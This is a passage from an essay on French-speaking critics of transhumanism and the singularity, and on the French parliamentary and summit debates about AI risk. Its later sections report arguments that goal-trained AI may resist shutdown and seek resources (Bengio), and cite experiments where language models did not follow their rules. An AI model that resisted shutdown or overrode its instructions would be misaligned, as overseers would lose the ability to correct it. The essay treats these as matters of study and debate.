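Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, grew up in the 1940s. In *Cybernetics Is an Antihumanism* (2008), Dupuy argues that its founders aimed to mechanise the mind rather than humanise the machine, although people usually associate the field with the question of whether a machine could think. He sums up their message in the manner of Molière: "Madame, you pride yourself so on thinking. And yet, you are only a machine!" In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled the brain as a network of simple logical units. The cyberneticians concluded that such a network could produce any behaviour that can be described unambiguously in a finite number of words. They explained the will as negative feedback, the principle behind a thermostat.

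The German philosopher Martin Heidegger saw cybernetics as the height of humanism, because it extended human mastery to everything. French structuralists, many of them influenced by Heidegger, used cybernetics for the opposite purpose, to get rid of the conscious human subject. Dupuy thinks both were right, and compares the mind to a seesaw, where "no raising up can occur without a concomitant lowering". The mind rises to the position of a god as the engineer of minds, but it also sinks to the level of an object as the thing to be engineered.

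This leads to the question that matters most to Dupuy: if we are machines, in whose name will we decide what to make of ourselves? Our purposes would be by-products of a blind mechanism, so they could not justify the choice. The new powers therefore increase the need for ethics, while the view of the mind behind them weakens its basis.

Dupuy's critique does not imply that the technology will fail. He considers it a serious error to see the genome as a computer program, but grants that the error has had considerable technological consequences. He had warned in 2004 that technological success would make such ideas impossible to challenge. Unlike Ganascia, he therefore offers no reassurance about what machines can do.

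### The nanotechnological dream

Dupuy also wrote a report for the French government in 2004, with the senior civil servant Françoise Roure, on the ethics and industrial prospects of nanotechnology. In the 2008 essay, he finds the philosophy behind NBIC convergence in a short verse from the American report of 2002, in which cognitive scientists think of a thing, nanotechnologists build it, biologists implement it and computer scientists control it.

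Dupuy concludes that humanity will lose control of its creations by design, rather than through accident or terrorism. He quotes the American writer Kevin Kelly, who held that a technology's power is proportional to its "out-of-controlness". An engineer who wants to build something like a living organism must want it to surprise him. In the 2005 lecture, Dupuy traces this ambition to the mathematician John von Neumann, who conjectured in 1948 that machines below a certain level of complexity can make only simpler machines, while those above it can make more complex ones. This resembles the intelligence explosion that Good described seventeen years later. Dupuy was writing about artificial life, but a reader in 2026 may well think of machine learning, whose engineers train systems they can't fully predict.

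Dupuy sees the programme as rooted in what Anders called Promethean shame, the shame of having been born instead of made. He worries that religion and science have together removed every outside limit, so a free society has to set its own. He doesn't accuse scientists of playing God, and points out that the Bible presents humans as co-creators.

Dupuy says less about the singularity than his reputation as its critic suggests. The 2008 essay mentions neither the singularity nor Kurzweil. It quotes *The Spike*, a book by the Australian writer Damien Broderick about much the same predicted break, but only on designing things better than evolution does. Dupuy's 2007 paper on nanoethics discusses Kurzweil without mentioning the singularity. Dupuy classes Kurzweil's books as hype, but takes them seriously because dreams shape research whether or not they come true. Kurzweil had called disease and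 death at any age a calamity and a problem to overcome. Dupuy answers that people cannot find meaning in something they only want to eliminate. He also accuses Kurzweil of claiming to know the essence of the human species, but explicitly declines to judge whether the science would work. His argument is against the transhumanist pursuit of immortality, and the forecast for 2045 could be correct even if he is right.

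The 2008 essay ends with a story that bears on mind uploading, though Dupuy does not make the connection. In Vienna in 1945, the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl treated a man whose wife had died a few months after they had both survived the concentration camps. Frankl asked him whether he would want a woman exactly like her, with all her memories and jokes, if God gave Frankl the power to create one. The man said no and started a new life. Dupuy takes this to show that we love a person and not a list of characteristics. That is a good reason to doubt that a copy could replace someone for the people who loved them. It doesn't show that the copy would lack a mind, or rule out Kurzweil's hope that the copied person would survive in it.

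### Blackford's reply

The essay appeared in an issue of the online magazine *The Global Spiral* devoted to criticism of transhumanism. The Australian philosopher Russell Blackford (2008) gave a scathing reply in *Dupuy's "anti-humanism" paper*. He argued that the claim about raising and lowering relies on two meanings of "object". An Object-1 is anything that we can act on and change. An Object-2 is something that lacks the properties that give a being moral standing, such as sentience, reason and the ability to reflect on its own values. Someone who diets, reads a book about overcoming shyness or drinks coffee to wake up is treating himself as an Object-1, but not necessarily as an Object-2. The same is true of how a sports trainer or psychiatrist treats a willing client.

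Dupuy found it ironic that American scientists had fought creationism in schools and now wanted to design living things. Blackford rejected this too, since one can consistently hold that nobody designed livers and that people design watches. He also thought that the resources of ethics were growing, because we understand morality better than our ancestors did. Even if we are physical things with a long evolutionary history, he argued, we still have the sentience and reason that we value.

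This removes the irony and refutes any argument that infers "we are mere things" directly from "we can change ourselves". It does less to answer Dupuy's question about whose purposes should guide the change. A man on a diet can judge the result by the values he had when he began, but if he could rewrite those values too, he would judge it by whatever values the process had given him.

A commenter on Blackford's post made a similar point. He was evidently the novelist Greg Egan, since he was addressed as Greg and referred to the story "Axiomatic" as his own work. He found Dupuy's essay nearly unintelligible but thought it contained a reasonable fear. Minor genetic or pharmaceutical adjustments may be comparable to diet and exercise, he wrote, but the power to alter our entire mental landscape and ethics at will would not be. He compared it to standing in a minefield where only 1 per cent of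 the paths are safe and nobody has a map. His main concern was that people would learn to change minds before they could foresee the results, though he was not asking for a permanent ban. Another commenter cited C. S. Lewis, who argued that people who treat themselves as raw material end up controlled by mere appetite.

Blackford replied that he understood the vertigo but did not think remaking ourselves "all the way down" was a serious possibility. He was willing to add the problem to a list of warnings for transhumanists. His reply covers the modest changes he had in mind, but leaves Dupuy's question open for the complete remaking that some transhumanists hope for.

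### Does doomsaying apply to AI?

Dupuy does not appear to have applied enlightened doomsaying to AI. In his Stanford University profile, *Jean-Pierre Dupuy*, he lists the disasters he has in mind, from nuclear war to financial meltdown, and gives synthetic biology and human genome editing as examples of runaway technology.

Dupuy comes closest in the 2022 article, where he discusses existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In his summary of Bostrom's idea, losing those prospects means failing to become posthuman, which is narrower than what many people who use the term intend. He writes that transhumanists admit that pursuing their goal maximises the danger of extinction, because it relies on synthetic biology, nanobiotechnology and artificial intelligence. He does not discuss AI separately from the other two. He compares the transhumanist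 utopia to the eye of a cyclone, calm at the centre but surrounded by winds that grow more violent the closer one gets.

Any application to AI is therefore the reader's own inference. Jonas's paradox applies easily, since companies and governments that believed a warning might slow down, and the people who gave it would then look foolish. Deterrence applies less well, because competitors in a technological race have a reason to hurry, while a nuclear standoff gives each side a reason to hold back.

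In the same article, Dupuy takes an argument from the investor Peter Thiel that raises a further difficulty for his method. Suppose a share will be worth $100 if capitalism survives and nothing if it doesn't, and an investor puts the chance of survival at 10 per cent. The share should be worth $10 today. Thiel suggests that investors in the great bubbles paid close to $100 because they ignored every future in which they were ruined. Dupuy concludes that a vague, unexamined fear of catastrophe drives extreme optimism, and that rational doomsaying is needed instead. But enlightened doomsaying assumes that people who believe in a disaster will work to prevent it, and Thiel's investors responded to the prospect of disaster by investing more.

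## Other French-speaking critics and the French debate on AI risk

### Why people want the posthuman

Dupuy borrowed the idea of Promethean shame from Günther Anders. In *L’avenir du posthumanisme ou les limites de l’humain*, the French philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier (2023) extends it with the work of the sociologist Alain Ehrenberg, who holds that depression, a weariness with being oneself, has replaced guilt as the typical distress of modern societies. Besnier thinks that people who feel outclassed by their own machines come to want the human to end.

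Anders also described the unhappiness of being one of a kind. A factory can replace a broken product with an identical one, but nobody can replace a person, so each of us must die. He told of a dying man who asked whether he could be preserved like tinned fruit. Mind uploading is meant to offer roughly what that man wanted.

Besnier then says that transhumanists hope to eliminate natural birth, suffering, illness, ageing and death. He argues that eliminating all of these would eliminate the human being too. Someone who awaits the singularity as salvation therefore doesn't believe in progress, because progress is continuous and preserves humanity, while the singularity is a break. For this reason he refuses to count transhumanists among the heirs of the Enlightenment.

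Besnier's argument works only if vulnerability is what makes us human. Anaesthetics and vaccines removed much of our vulnerability without making anyone less human, and it is hard to say at what point reducing vulnerability becomes abolishing it. Besnier is also explaining why people want the forecast to come true, but it could come true whether or not anyone wants it to.

The neurobiologists Danièle Tritsch and Jean Mariani focus on who profits from transhumanist hopes. In *Transhumanisme*, an opinion piece in CNRS Le Journal that does not represent the CNRS's official position, they attack a "marketing of fear" and an "economy of promises". The promise is that with enough investment, disease will vanish, brains will improve and nobody will grow old. They write mostly about such promises and say very little about fear, so their criticism differs from Ganascia's complaint about companies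 that advertise the danger.

Tritsch and Mariani's best argument is biological. To copy a person into a computer, researchers would need to know how a brain works and also what makes one person's brain different from another's. Tritsch and Mariani say that biology currently has no explanation for how a brain becomes a particular self. This is a good reason to doubt that uploading is close, but it doesn't affect Good's intelligence explosion, since a machine that designs better machines need not be a copy of a person.

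### Authority and the myth of the robot

Éric Sadin, a French writer and philosopher, is concerned with machines that already exist. In *L'Intelligence artificielle ou l'enjeu du siècle* (2018), he argues that computers once stored and sorted information, whereas AI systems now tell us what is true and what to do about it. The pressure to comply is mild when a navigation app suggests a route, stronger when a program advises a bank to refuse a loan, and stronger still when warehouse workers carry out spoken orders from a machine all day.

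Sadin's argument does not depend on superintelligence. A mediocre system can have this kind of authority if people defer to it, and it may do more harm than a good one. But people have long deferred to maps, doctors and loan officers, so the new element must be the scale of the deference or the difficulty of appealing a decision.

The philosopher Anne Alombert, in *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?*, thinks the debate about the singularity poses the problem badly. She draws on Gilbert Simondon, a French philosopher of technology who in 1958 criticised what he called the mythical representation of the robot, in which people treat the machine as a double of man, with a soul and a life of its own, and forget that people design, build and use it. Georges Canguilhem, who supervised Simondon's thesis, argued similarly in a 1980 lecture that expressions such as "artificial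 brain" began as useful models for scientists and ended up as advertising, which uses an anonymous machine to hide the people who make the decisions.

Alombert still sees risks in the technology. In her view, mental work is being automated, and we should ask what happens to people who hand over their writing. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, King Thamous warns the god who invented writing that people who rely on texts will stop training their memories. Alombert similarly expects people who rely on language models to lose practice in expressing themselves. She also expects culture to become more uniform, because the models generate the most probable sequences of words, and later models will learn from text that earlier ones produced. She prefers systems like Wikipedia, where contributors argue over a text under open rules.

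The worry about lost practice is credible however clever the machines become. Her claim that these systems eliminate everything new is too strong, since AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Simondon's point also has a limit, because people can lose control of machines they built, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

### Roux's reply

Marc Roux of the French transhumanist association thinks many critics are criticising an early, radical form of the movement. In *Entre le désir d'améliorer l'homme et la peur de le perdre*, Roux (2017) writes that French commentators discovered transhumanism in the early 2000s and described it as it had been in California around 1980: individualist, libertarian, and indifferent to inequality and the environment, although it had already changed by then. In surveys of the World Transhumanist Association, which had about 2,000 members, more than 40 per cent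 identified as technoprogressives, a left-wing current, and about 20 per cent as libertarians.

Translation added to the confusion. Roux says that for American transhumanists a "posthuman" is a greatly improved human, while many French-speaking critics take it to mean something that comes after the human and must therefore be inhuman. This is a fair reply to Besnier, who defines the posthuman future as one in which we have disappeared as humans. It also applies to Alombert, who in 2025 still called Kurzweil the founder of transhumanism, although Roux's history of the movement begins with others.

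However, Roux concedes that the libertarian version won among the heads of the large technology companies, and he says that they are the ones who make transhumanism real. A critic worried about power can therefore reasonably attack their ideas and pay little attention to an association of 2,000 people.

Roux mostly agrees with Ganascia about the singularity. He calls it a spiritual eschatology, meaning a doctrine about the end of the world, and says that its supporters repeat Moore's law like a mantra. Although he does not believe in the singularity, he takes the risks of very capable AI seriously and credits Bostrom with the arguments behind the warnings of 2015.

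### Whom Parliament heard

OPECST is the French parliament's joint office of deputies and senators for assessing science and technology. Its 2017 report on AI, *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée*, is the best source for judging whether the critics influenced policy. The rapporteurs, de Ganay and Gillot (2017), describe theories of the singularity as a dystopian prophecy that nobody can demonstrate scientifically. OPECST adopted their report unanimously on 14 March 2017.

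Their position is milder than that phrase suggests. They write that it makes no sense to deny the possibility of strong AI, and that it is just as unreasonable to announce a date for it. By strong AI they mean a machine with the general abilities of a human. In the official summary, de Ganay and Gillot call the threat of superintelligence uncertain in the long term and a fantasy in the short and medium term.

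Some of their evidence is now out of date. They point out that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could not talk or tell a cat from a dog, but a single model can now do both. They also say that no serious argument supported the open letter of January 2015, in which 700 researchers and entrepreneurs warned about AI. This is odd, because they had met Bostrom and listed his *Superintelligence* in their bibliography.

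Ganascia's influence on the report is documented. The rapporteurs consulted him for their feasibility study, met him again in November 2016 and heard him at a public hearing on 19 January 2017. They cite his testimony to support the view that human-like machines are still far off, and they list his newly published *Le mythe de la singularité*. But they cite the roboticist Raja Chatila at greater length on the same point, along with Yann LeCun, the French researcher who then ran AI research at Facebook. They would probably have reached the same conclusion without Ganascia.

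De Ganay and Gillot ask whether the technology companies and Elon Musk talk about extinction as a smokescreen to prevent discussion of privacy and the use of data. This closely resembles Ganascia's image of the arsonist firefighter, but they don't attribute the idea to him, and they give the companies the benefit of the doubt.

Dupuy appears neither in the rapporteurs' list of people they met nor in their bibliography. They reject a broad use of the precautionary principle because it would hold back French research, whereas Dupuy rejects the principle because he thinks it is too weak to make people act. Sadin has three books in the bibliography and is mentioned as a participant in a conference that the rapporteurs attended. Besnier appears as co-author of a book on neuroscience. The rapporteurs also met an association that campaigns against AI, so not everyone they heard from was sceptical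 about the danger.

From 2016, Ganascia worked with Thierry Berthier and Olivier Kempf, two specialists in cyberdefence and strategy, on a scenario in which AI systems help to cause a military crisis. The systems have no wish to harm anyone and do not understand what they are doing, and they use only abilities that already existed or were in development. The danger comes from a chain of human choices and automatic processes, each harmless on its own. The scenario does not involve human extinction, but it shows that Ganascia knew a machine without a will could still contribute to a disaster.

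De Ganay and Gillot recommend "red buttons" that let people switch a system off. Chatila told them that by the time anyone needs the button it is too late, so people must monitor the system constantly and catch problems early. The rapporteurs add that a sudden stop can itself have serious and unpredictable effects. They therefore take loss of control more seriously in their practical advice than in their language about fantasies.

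### From the Villani report to the Paris summit

The next major report came from Cédric Villani, a mathematician and deputy whom the prime minister had asked to study AI. When Villani presented it to OPECST on 5 April 2018, the office's president mentioned the 2017 report as earlier work on the same subject. Villani's team had used that report among many other sources and had heard about 450 people. Ganascia's testimony may have reached the government this way, but so did many other opinions. Villani's discussion of ethics focuses on opaque algorithms, discrimination and autonomous weapons.

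Lawmakers continued to consult Ganascia. During the 2018–2019 session, a bioethics mission of the Assemblée nationale heard him on AI in medicine, including its effect on the doctor-patient relationship. The hearing shows he had a good reputation in Parliament, but it is not evidence that he changed anyone's mind about the singularity.

In March 2024 a government commission on AI published its recommendations and warned against both excessive pessimism and excessive optimism. Its members included LeCun and Mistral's Arthur Mensch, so the commission could hear doubts about superintelligence without inviting any of the philosophers.

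OPECST returned to the subject the same year after a joint request from both chambers, a procedure it described as rare. Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin presented the new report as a continuation of the 2017 one and made 18 recommendations, five of them for the coming summit in Paris. The full report, available from the Sénat, treats generative AI as the main innovation since 2017.

The summit took place on 10 and 11 February 2025. Its joint declaration, which the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign, called for inclusive and sustainable AI and covered access, jobs, energy use and international governance. It mentioned safety but not extinction or the singularity. Ganascia, Sadin and Alombert could all welcome most of these priorities, but the French government had its own reasons for them. President Macron used the summit to announce about €109 billion of AI investment, and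 talk of extinction would not have helped attract investors.

### French-speaking dissenters

Laurent Alexandre accepts that machines will overtake us and wants France to move faster on AI. According to Besnier, who has written a book with him, Alexandre thinks we must board the train of AI or stay on the platform as the "chimpanzees of the future". The image suits a country worried about falling behind, but it leaves out the possibility that people could slow AI down or change its direction. The 2017 rapporteurs heard Alexandre as well as Ganascia, so Parliament did not listen only to critics.

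Yoshua Bengio makes the most serious case for worrying about loss of control. Bengio was born in Paris, works in Montreal and shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton. He argues that a system trained to reach goals may learn to resist being switched off and to gain resources, because both help with almost any goal. This argument does not depend on machines having a will, so Ganascia's point that they have none does not answer it. Bengio proposes building AI that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.

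He also chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, published shortly before the Paris summit. The report lists loss of control among the risks and acknowledges that experts disagree widely about how likely it is. The summit's hosts therefore had this argument available when they chose to emphasize other topics.

Campaign groups in France make similar arguments. In September 2025, the Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a Paris organisation for AI safety research and education, helped launch a call for governments to agree on "red lines" that AI must not cross. Pause IA wants an international halt to the development of the most powerful systems. Both groups warn of what could happen if nobody acts, so they do not need Dupuy's enlightened doomsaying, which treats the future as fixed.

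Paul Jorion, a Belgian anthropologist who worked on AI in the late 1980s, says that the singularity happened in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. This date is hard to accept if the singularity means change too fast to foresee or control. GPT-4 astonished many people, but it also made elementary mistakes, and people could still follow developments a year later. The date makes more sense as the point when a machine could converse competently on almost any subject.

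### How far AI may go

The philosopher Daniel Andler and the cognitive scientist Mehdi Khamassi offer a way to sort out such claims. In *IA, quo vadis ?*, a chapter for a book due in autumn 2026, Andler and Khamassi (2025) examine an argument by two AI experts, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, that AGI is already here. The two experts mean that a system can do almost any information task humans can, if people can state the task in ordinary language and measure the quality of the answer. Andler and Khamassi reply that this is less than doing everything human intelligence can do, and much less than having an intelligence of the same kind as ours. Jorion's claim is plausible only on the weakest of these standards.

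Andler and Khamassi also explain why test scores can mislead. We expect a person who solves very hard problems to manage easy ones, but AI systems can succeed at advanced mathematics and then fail where a child would not. When asked how long 30 shirts take to dry in the sun if five shirts take five hours, ChatGPT answered 30 hours. Newer models avoid many of these traps, but we can still infer less from a system's success at one hard task than from a person's.

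Unlike many French critics, Andler and Khamassi expect AI to become "surpuissante", or overpowering, perhaps within years or decades. They imagine a strange intelligence that never passes through a human stage. It would give us correct answers that we could not have found ourselves, by methods we would not understand. They think such a system could escape our control, but that fears of it enslaving or exterminating us are exaggerated.

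Andler and Khamassi argue mainly that AI has only borrowed autonomy. For example, an "autonomous" submarine sent to recover an object from a wreck chooses its own path, but a person chose the mission. They suggest that AI would be truly dangerous only if it could set its own purposes, and they find it hard to understand how it could.

Yet other parts of the same chapter weaken this reassurance. A robot told to move an object as fast as possible may throw and break it, although the robot has no purpose of its own. Andler and Khamassi also cite experiments from 2024 in which language models did not reliably follow the rules they were given. A powerful system that badly misreads its instructions could do enormous damage even without purposes of its own.

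They would rather worry about the few people who control AI, and here they draw explicitly on Ganascia. They credit *Le mythe de la singularité* with the point that company heads who warn about AI have both a marketing and a political motive, since they want governments considering regulation to treat them as indispensable experts.

The dispute continued in autumn 2026, when French press articles rejected scenarios of human extinction and LeCun answered Musk's claim that the singularity had begun. LeCun had already objected to the idea of a sudden break in a 2016 article that de Ganay and Gillot quote. He asked why anyone should believe in a moment when machines become superior to us. He expected them simply to grow more intelligent and easier to use, and so to amplify our own intelligence.

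But LeCun does not want machines to remain passive tools. Andler and Khamassi describe his 2022 proposal for machines with built-in curiosity, which would decide for themselves what to explore and learn. Engineers would program this curiosity, so Ganascia could say that the machines have no will. The machines would still choose many of their own aims, and Andler and Khamassi, following the AI researcher Stuart Russell, warn that the more autonomy people give a machine, the more likely it is to act against human values.
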